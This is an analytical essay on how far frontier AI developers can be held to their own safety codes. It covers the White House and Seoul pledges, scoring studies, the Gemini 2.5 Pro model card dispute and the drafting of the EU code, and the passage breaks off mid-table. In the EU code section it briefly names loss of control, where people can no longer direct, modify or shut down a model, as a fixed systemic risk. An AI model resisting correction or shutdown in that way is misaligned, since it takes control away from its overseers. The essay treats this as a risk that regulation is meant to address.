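# Accountability under self-regulatory codes of practice for frontier AI developers

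## What these codes are and what accountability requires

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of March 2025, they included Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Many of them work under safety codes, in which a company promises to test its models for certain dangers and to restrict or withhold a model that proves dangerous. Some companies wrote their codes alone. Governments brokered others or drafted them with industry, and a few legislatures now require such codes. In every case the developer keeps a large say over what it has promised, so it is unclear how far outsiders can hold it to the promise.

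The codes cover a fairly narrow range of severe harms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned from independent experts, found that most developers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model carrying out AI research by itself. A few also cover other risks, such as harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind), unlawful discrimination at scale (NVIDIA) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere). Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery receive less emphasis, although both are prominent risks. These choices matter for accountability because a company cannot be held to its code for a risk that the code leaves out.

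### Four forms of rule

The encyclopedia entry *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) describes self-regulation as a wide range of arrangements, from private ordering without any legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Four forms of rule along that range matter for frontier AI.

The most private kind of code is a company's own policy, which the developer writes, publishes and can revise when it likes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. At least 12 companies had published or announced such a policy by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

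Governments play a larger part in brokered pledges, in which officials bring companies together to sign a common text, as they did at the White House in 2023 and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 developers signed. No law requires signatories to keep these pledges. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, describes enforcement under industry self-regulation as relying on reputation, contract and bilateral pressure. The Seoul text also leaves each company to set out its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable".

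In a co-regulatory code, industry helps draft the text under a public authority, and firms may sign it to show that they comply with a law. An example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code), which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The fourth form is a law that requires developers to publish and follow a policy but lets them write it, such as California's SB 53.

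One document can take several of these forms at once. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies committed to safety frameworks at Seoul, and that legislation in Europe and California increasingly requires them. A text that began as a private policy may therefore become the standard a public authority holds the developer to, so what the developer put into it matters a good deal.

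### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, the developer will add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The developer commonly tests the model's capabilities first, adds safeguards, and then assesses the remaining risk, often through red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail or misbehave.

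The "if" in such a commitment is a threshold, a predefined level of capability or risk at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Applying a threshold requires a test, a score, the level that the score is supposed to indicate, and a promised response. For example, researchers have built a simulated corporate network in which a full cyberattack takes 32 steps, and they record how far an AI agent gets. A developer could use a test like this to help judge which level a model has reached. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the level "High" if, among other possibilities, it removes bottlenecks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI promises security controls and safeguards at that level. At the next level, "Critical", it promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a specified standard.

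The link between the score and the level is weak because the wording doesn't specify how many of the 32 steps would count as "High", or how well a simulated network represents a reasonably hardened target. Under a company's own policy, the developer makes those judgments. Anterola and colleagues found that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, which makes it hard for a third party to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

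Developers also differ over what a threshold should measure. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do. Google DeepMind's, in its framework of September 2025, describes an outcome, namely enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as

*E = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. The contribution of AI is the value of *E* with AI minus its value without, summed over all routes. A further multiplier adjusts for the way the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's own service, falls below 1 for vetted customers, and can exceed 1 if anyone may download the model and strip out its protections. On this reckoning the same capability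 can mean quite different amounts of risk, and one model may reach OpenAI's "High" while staying below Google DeepMind's line. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The numbers that Anterola and colleagues feed into the formula are, by their own account, illustrative guesses, so for now its use is to make different promises comparable. It cannot yet tell a regulator where to draw the line.

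The promised responses vary too. Meta promises to withhold a model at its "High" risk level and to stop development at "Critical". At NVIDIA's top level, a committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which a model counts as critical "if we assess that it would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". The developer makes that assessment itself, and the word "uniquely" makes the threshold hard to meet. A model that made an attack much easier but was not indispensable to it would fall into a lower level, where the developer weighs the risks against the benefits of release.

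Aviation and nuclear power use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI frameworks typically do not. xAI and Magic tie thresholds to benchmark scores, but these scores measure capability rather than the probability or size of harm. Anterola and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of 12 published policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and accountability mechanisms in all 12, although the significance of the last finding depends on what is meant by accountability.

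### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word as a synonym for openness or for good conduct in general, which Bovens thought made it nearly useless for analysis.

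Here the actor is the developer, and the conduct might be its decision to release a model after a worrying test result. The forum is whoever receives the account, which may be a regulator, a parliament, a court, an auditor or the public. Bovens requires an obligation to explain, but it can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. A voluntary commitment can therefore create accountability in principle. The forum must be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and then approve or condemn that conduct. Consequences include fines, bad publicity and a veto over the actor's decision. The forum need not impose them itself; an ombudsman, for example, may expose a failure and leave parliament to act.

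Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens sides with those who include them, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from the non-committal provision of information. Later scholarship keeps much the same structure. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, for example, divides accountability into giving reasons, debate and judgement, and consequences.

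Bovens was writing about officials and public bodies in the European Union, so applying his account to private companies needs some care. A minister in a parliamentary system answers to parliament from the first day in office, but a developer has a dedicated forum for the safety of its models only where a law, a contract or its own promise creates one.

The most common practice in the field is to publish information. When developers release a model, they usually issue a system card, a public document on the model's tests and safeguards. The card provides information, and if it includes reasons for the release, the developer has begun to explain its decision. However, the card is not addressed to anyone in particular, and a reader who notices a missing test has no right to an answer. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability but insists that it is not enough, because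 it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. He observes that public reporting by agencies often lacks the possibility of judgement and sanction.

A system card that draws bad press probably does sometimes count as accountability, since Bovens accepts a journalist as a forum and damage to reputation as a consequence. But the company still chooses what goes into the card and whether to reply to critics, and the outcome depends on someone outside having the time and skill to spot what is wrong. Publication therefore reliably supplies the first part of accountability but only occasionally leads to the others. Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

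### Enforced self-regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes how a firm could write its own rules and still answer for them. The book calls this enforced self-regulation and places it midway between voluntary self-regulation and direct government command. The state compels each firm to write rules for its own circumstances. Public interest groups comment on the draft, and an agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax. The firm then sets up an independent compliance group that does most of the inspecting, while government inspectors audit the group. If management overrules the group, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

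"Enforced" here means both that the state requires the firm to regulate itself and that the state can punish breaches of the privately written rules. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish their model from co-regulation, in which an industry association sets rules for its members with some government oversight. They knew of no complete example of their model, but they found parts of it in use. American coal companies, for instance, wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and submitted them for official approval. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan.

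The case for letting firms write the rules is mostly about knowledge and speed. Braithwaite studied an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year for more than a week each time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year. The company's inspectors also knew the products better and had a better idea of where to look. Rules for a single firm can change as soon as that firm and its agency agree, whereas a general rule has to wait until it suits a whole industry. This argument is strong for AI, because the people who best understand a new model tend to work for the company that built it, and the capabilities that a threshold describes can change within months. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from consumer products and energy that policy should build on industry expertise but also establish ways to verify safety claims independently.

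The case against self-regulation is that firms may be more capable than the state of regulating their activities but are, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, "not necessarily more willing". A voluntary programme will stop misconduct that costs the company money, but the company will commonly ignore advice that would cost it more than a little. Firms can also draft rules with gaps that suit them, and their lawyers will study the text for longer than any official can. Ayres and Braithwaite admit they have no satisfactory answer to this, though they suspect that long general rules are just as easy to evade.

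Competition makes the problem worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one AI company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. Developers recognise this difficulty; Google DeepMind, for example, states that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

Enforced self-regulation deals with developers' motives by requiring approval beforehand and punishing violations afterwards. Frontier AI clearly lacks the approval step. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable. The industry can't easily fix this alone. *Beyond Training* concludes that pure self-regulation blocks three of the governance measures it examined, because each needs a trusted third party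 to make the developer's attestation meaningful. An agency that took on this task would need enough expertise to tell a strict threshold from a lax one.

### Four questions for each code

Codes that look alike on paper can differ greatly in how far they make a developer answerable, and four questions bring out the differences.

Who defines the risk? Whoever does so decides which conduct the developer will ever have to explain.

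A forum needs a standard to judge a developer by. If the developer sets that standard and can also change it, the developer may be able to drop a promise by revising the standard, without ever breaking the promise.

Accountability depends on who sees the evidence and when. A regulator that receives test results before a model's release can object while the release can still be stopped. A regulator that receives them months later can only judge the release after the fact, and the public may be unable to judge it at all from a shortened version of the results.

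A developer that breaks its promise may face a fine, a court case, an awkward hearing, bad press or no consequence at all. For Bovens, the possibility of a consequence is enough, but the developer has to take that possibility into account when it decides whether to release a model.

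## The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how well they were kept

Leading AI developers made their first major safety pledges to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a three-page list of eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

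The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to keep their models secure and to earn the public's trust. These promises applied only to sufficiently powerful models, and the White House changed the threshold between rounds. In July 2023 the commitments covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then consisted of systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September they covered models more powerful than any the company itself had already produced. The July wording makes it hard to hold a company to its promises, because "current" could mean at the time of signing or at the time of a later release. If it means the latter, a company that stays slightly behind its rivals never releases a model that its promises cover.

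### Scoring companies against the White House commitments

The White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did next. Wang and colleagues tried to find out from public documents. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. A company earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, for example, if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored what all 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

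The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Average scores varied even more across commitments than across companies.

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
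| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the commitment to protect them, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because of Palantir, which they list among 11 companies that scored zero but credit with 100% in their detailed table. Either average is the lowest for any commitment. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company that described its defences in full would help thieves. But each of the three practices that the researchers looked for was documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

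The 92% at the top of the table is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark and were counted as meeting the commitment. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for any step that fitted a commitment, even where the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.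 The researchers came to doubt whether such high-level commitments meant much.

Companies did best where they had their own reasons to act. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, both through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws do not fit this pattern, because eight of the 16 companies scored zero even though a company that offers such rewards has good reason to publicise them.

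It is hard to say how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, their scores partly reflect what they were doing before they signed.

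Several companies had published accounts of how they had kept their promises, and the researchers disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta counted its public releases of information about its models as sharing information with companies and governments, which made that commitment indistinguishable from the one on public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not specify whether they covered its AI systems. Nobody was responsible for judging such claims. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require evidence, such as a report, six months after signing, on what the company has done about each promise.

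### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit. The 16 companies that signed included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and described the steps it would take to stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

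The promise to hold back a model goes further than anything in the White House text, but what it requires depends on where each company sets its own thresholds. For example, if a company set its threshold at a model able to plan and carry out a biological attack unaided, it could release a model that gave a trained attacker substantial help and still keep its promise.

A plan by governments might have narrowed this freedom. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a standard that no company had written. In 2026, however, developers still differed even on whether a threshold should measure a model's capabilities or the harm that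 would result.

The companies agreed to publish the frameworks and to be transparent about how they carried out their commitments. Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text also set a deadline, with details of the thresholds due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Ten of the original 16 companies eventually published a framework. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates had still not done so when SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, prepared *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, many months after the deadline. SaferAI also names 01.AI and Minimax, which were not among the original 16, as having no framework. The position of IBM and Samsung is unclear, because they appear neither among the 12 companies whose frameworks SaferAI found nor among those it criticises for having none.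 xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August 2025.

The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline. The press, parliaments and governments could ask a company to explain itself, but the only consequence they could rely on was embarrassment. Embarrassment works best on companies with a reputation for safety to protect. A company that has published nothing also gives its critics less to examine than one that has published a weak framework.

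### What the published frameworks promised

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

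Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and G42 third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it had contributed to G42's framework. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. SaferAI calls them aspirational and borrowed them from industries with decades of practice. But inexperience can't fully explain the low scores, because a framework that combined the best passage any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

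The gap was widest in governance, where such a composite would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, and appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet eight of the 12 frameworks scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A forum judging a developer's conduct depends on such officers and reports for evidence.

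SaferAI also assessed whether anyone outside the company had a say in how much risk was acceptable. A framework could earn marks for a structured process of consulting the public or for specifying when a regulator's input was required. Eleven companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for stating that it drew on "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public or a regulator.

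These zeros hardly affect the totals. The criterion counts for half of a component that is worth 20% of a section, which in turn is worth 35% of one of the four quarters:

*0.50 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.009*

A company whose consultation with both the public and its regulators was exemplary would gain less than one percentage point overall. This low weight is defensible in a measure of risk management, since a company can manage risk competently without asking anyone else how much of it to accept. The totals are less suitable as a measure of accountability, because who accepts the risk is central to accountability.

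### One threshold, scored

OpenAI's framework shows how a well-worded threshold differs from one that an outsider can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it the joint-highest mark for defining its thresholds in words and described one of them, for AI self-improvement, as "especially good". A model reaches the "Critical" level in this area if it amounts to a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of such an improvement.

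SaferAI gave OpenAI's thresholds as a whole 50% for their definition in words and 25% for their definition in numbers. OpenAI got nothing for tracking changes in the outside world, such as attackers' growing skills. SaferAI weights these three marks at 45%, 45% and 10%:

*0.45 × 50 + 0.45 × 25 + 0.10 × 0 = 33.75*

OpenAI earned about a third of the marks available for its thresholds. It received 10% for security, because it requires controls that meet a "High standard" without defining how much security would be enough. Its overall score for analysing and evaluating risk was 28%, the highest of the 12 companies.

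Even the threshold that the scorers singled out would be difficult to hold OpenAI to. It contains a baseline and a ratio, so someone could in principle measure whether a model had crossed it. But OpenAI holds the records of how long progress took in 2024 and decides what counts as a generational improvement. The faster pace must also last for several months, so nobody could confirm a crossing until long after it had begun. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling the test a lagging indicator. The superhuman research agent is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework attaches no number to it.

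### Changing the promise

A developer can also avoid being held to its own threshold by rewriting it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had good reasons to drop the thresholds, but it gave no clear justification, so outsiders had little chance to judge those reasons.

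Google DeepMind made smaller changes in the same direction. In the second version of its framework, the threshold for automated AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating" from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as an example. The third version, published in September 2025, kept the phrase but dropped the dates and the example. The second version also named three internal councils with a role in governing risk, whereas the third refers to an "appropriate governance function". Under the second version, a parliamentary committee investigating who had approved a release would have known which bodies to ask about.

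*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* interprets such changes cautiously, since a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. SaferAI mainly criticizes the companies for not explaining the changes. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it did publish extensive reasons. SaferAI concludes that the current frameworks are better suited to a company's internal experiments with risk management than to external accountability.

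### What a score leaves out

Scores of this kind are based on what a company writes in its framework, so a company will score well for a good framework it ignores and badly for a thin one, even if its engineers are careful. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The criteria also check only whether a commitment is present, so a company can satisfy them with a threshold too high for any dangerous model to reach or with an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything.

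A company's place in public ratings depends heavily on what the raters count. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%. Other ratings include more evidence about conduct and put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch gives it 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also ranks it higher. SaferAI attributes the difference to its exclusive focus on frameworks, where Meta wrote more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models. The other ratings also counted such things as safety research and model cards.

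The ratings also go out of date quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as revised in 2026, still gives a score of 34% to Anthropic's policy of May 2025, although Anthropic had replaced that policy by then and no longer makes the promises in that form.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google scored 86% for public reporting in the White House study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024. But on 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. Google was promoting the model as its most capable and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported critics' view that the omission broke the promises Google had made to the US government and at Seoul.

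The card appeared almost a month after the release. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to pause AI development, the card did not at first mention any testing by outsiders. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them. Google had published further technical reports by June, but none named the testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

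In July Feryal Clark, a British technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance. She replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She added that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, was discussing the frameworks with all major developers, including Google DeepMind. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for a breach, so she could invoke little beyond that expectation.

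In August, a group of British parliamentarians took up the matter in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It relied on three promises Google had made in Seoul: to test models "before deploying" them, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate; to be publicly transparent about its testing; and to disclose how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved. The parliamentarians asked Google to commit to a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in TIME of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

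Google denied any breach. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company also stood by its reporting, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). But it acknowledged that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

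The complaint about testing is the weaker part of the case against Google. The words "as appropriate" let the company decide when it needs independent evaluators, and other outside testers may have had the model before its release. Google had also released the model as a preview, and the wording the parliamentarians quoted leaves unclear whether a public preview counts as deployment. PauseAI alleges only that Google violated the spirit of this commitment.

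The complaint about disclosure is much stronger. A promise to state how governments are involved, if at all, requires an answer even when no government is involved. Google left the information out of its model card and then refused to give it to journalists who asked. Five months after the release, and only under pressure from parliamentarians, it said that the institute had tested the model. The promise set no deadline for disclosure, which helps explain how Google could maintain throughout that it was keeping its promises.

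The episode held Google accountable to a limited extent. Journalists, campaigners and parliamentarians questioned the company, judged its conduct and brought it some bad publicity, and Google disclosed a fact that it had earlier withheld. None of them could delay the release or make the company name its other testers. The criticism also did not lead Google to make stricter commitments. SaferAI found that the framework Google published that September, a few weeks after the letter, contained no commitment to share evaluation results with the public.

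## Who defines systemic risk and acceptable risk in the EU code

No authority was responsible for deciding whether Google was keeping its Seoul promises, which is partly why Google could maintain in 2025 that it was. The European Union has created such an authority for developers that fall under its AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate what it calls systemic risks, and the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises them. The EU code describes how developers can assess and mitigate these risks, but it mostly leaves them to decide which risks beyond a short list are systemic and how much of any systemic risk is acceptable.

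Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

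### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which means capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely along the value chain, from a model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

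A separate rule determines which models the duties cover. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That figure is fairly easy to check, but it only identifies advanced models, so someone still has to decide which of their risks are systemic.

Most of the disagreement concerns the first condition. Suppose employers across Europe use one model to sort job applications, and it marks down applicants from certain minorities. The harm is large, it affects a fundamental right, and it spreads through every product built on the model. But much simpler software can also discriminate. If "specific to" means that a risk must arise from abilities only the most advanced models have, this risk may not qualify. It probably does qualify if the phrase also covers harms that advanced models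 make worse or spread further.

### Four fixed risks and an open list

The code settles the question for four risks. In its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues require every signatory to treat the following as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier to cause or more damaging;
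- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

A signatory may conclude that one of these risks is acceptable in its model, but it has to analyse the risk first.

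For every other risk, Measure 2.1 of the code sets a procedure and leaves the result to the signatory. One example is mental health, since some chatbots flatter their users to the point of encouraging delusions and self-harm, a concern that *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) raises. The signatory first lists risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It must draw on examples that include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, major accidents, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.

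The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list, including whether the harm grows with the model's capabilities or the number of users, how fast it can occur and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally, the signatory decides whether the risk is systemic. If it decides that harm to mental health, for example, is not systemic, the code does not require it to develop scenarios of how the harm might come about, test for it, bring in outside evaluators or set a threshold. The AI Office can still question the decision, because the signatory must describe in its confidential Model Report how it identified risks.

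### The dispute over fundamental rights

This arrangement emerged during drafting. Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 at an event with about 1,000 participants, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The first draft appeared that November and, according to Torchio and Goodger, listed six systemic risks. The second, published on 19 December, divided risks into two groups.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required signatories to treat five "selected" risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination, such as the widespread use of biased models in automated decisions about people's lives. It listed privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as "additional risks for consideration". Signatories committed to considering these additional risks in one part of the draft but were merely invited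 to do so in another. Large-scale discrimination was on the obligatory list, although Torchio and Goodger describe it as optional under this draft.

Discrimination lost its place among the selected systemic risks in the third draft, on 11 March 2025. The drafters also renamed the second group "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". *Human rights are universal, not optional*, a Tech Policy Press article, quotes a passage from the draft that made risk tiers, the code's version of thresholds, mandatory for the selected risks and optional for the rest. A developer could therefore have recognised discrimination as a systemic risk without defining a level at which it would act.

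One of the drafters' reasons was that they read the Act narrowly, so that a systemic risk had to arise from high-impact capabilities. Within a week, the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputed this reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy in connection with systemic risk. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it. If that finding holds more widely, at least some discrimination grows with capability and could satisfy even the narrow reading. However, the research concerns only one dialect and one kind of bias, and the Act's words "specific to" give the drafters' reading some support.

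The drafters also argued that other laws dealt better with risks to rights. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems, and a system built on a very advanced model may fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Even the provider of a high-risk system need only manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through adequate technical information. It may be unable to change a bias in someone else's model.
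- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require any assessment of risks to fundamental rights.
- EU data protection law can apply to AI models, but regulators have to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

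CDT makes a good case that these laws leave gaps in protection. Those gaps weaken the argument for excluding rights from the code, though they do not mean that a code about the most advanced models should fill all of them.

In April, 16 organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Their letter, which CDT published as *Civil society's urgent warning* and 5Rights Foundation as *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), responded to another argument for the third draft, that the code would be easy to comply with if it built on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories objected that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited dealt meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. If a public code takes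 its list of risks from companies' own policies, the companies will have already decided which harms they must account for.

According to the letter, negotiators who had worked on the Act for the European Parliament and the Council had also written to the Commission on 25 March with similar concerns. They rejected the narrow reading of systemic risk. A letter from legislators cannot change the meaning of a law they have already passed, but these negotiators had helped to write the definition.

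Companies had considerable influence over the drafters because a voluntary code is of little use if the most important developers refuse to sign it. Several companies, most of them foreign, repeatedly threatened not to sign, according to Torchio and Goodger, and officials in the US administration also tried to influence the text. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings and workshops. The civil society letter warned that the drafters were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, made the opposite criticism, that parts of the third draft were inflexible and went beyond the Act.

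The final code of 10 July 2025 was a compromise:

| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks, including most risks to rights | Which risks need tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | "Additional risks for consideration" | Every risk the signatory identifies as systemic |
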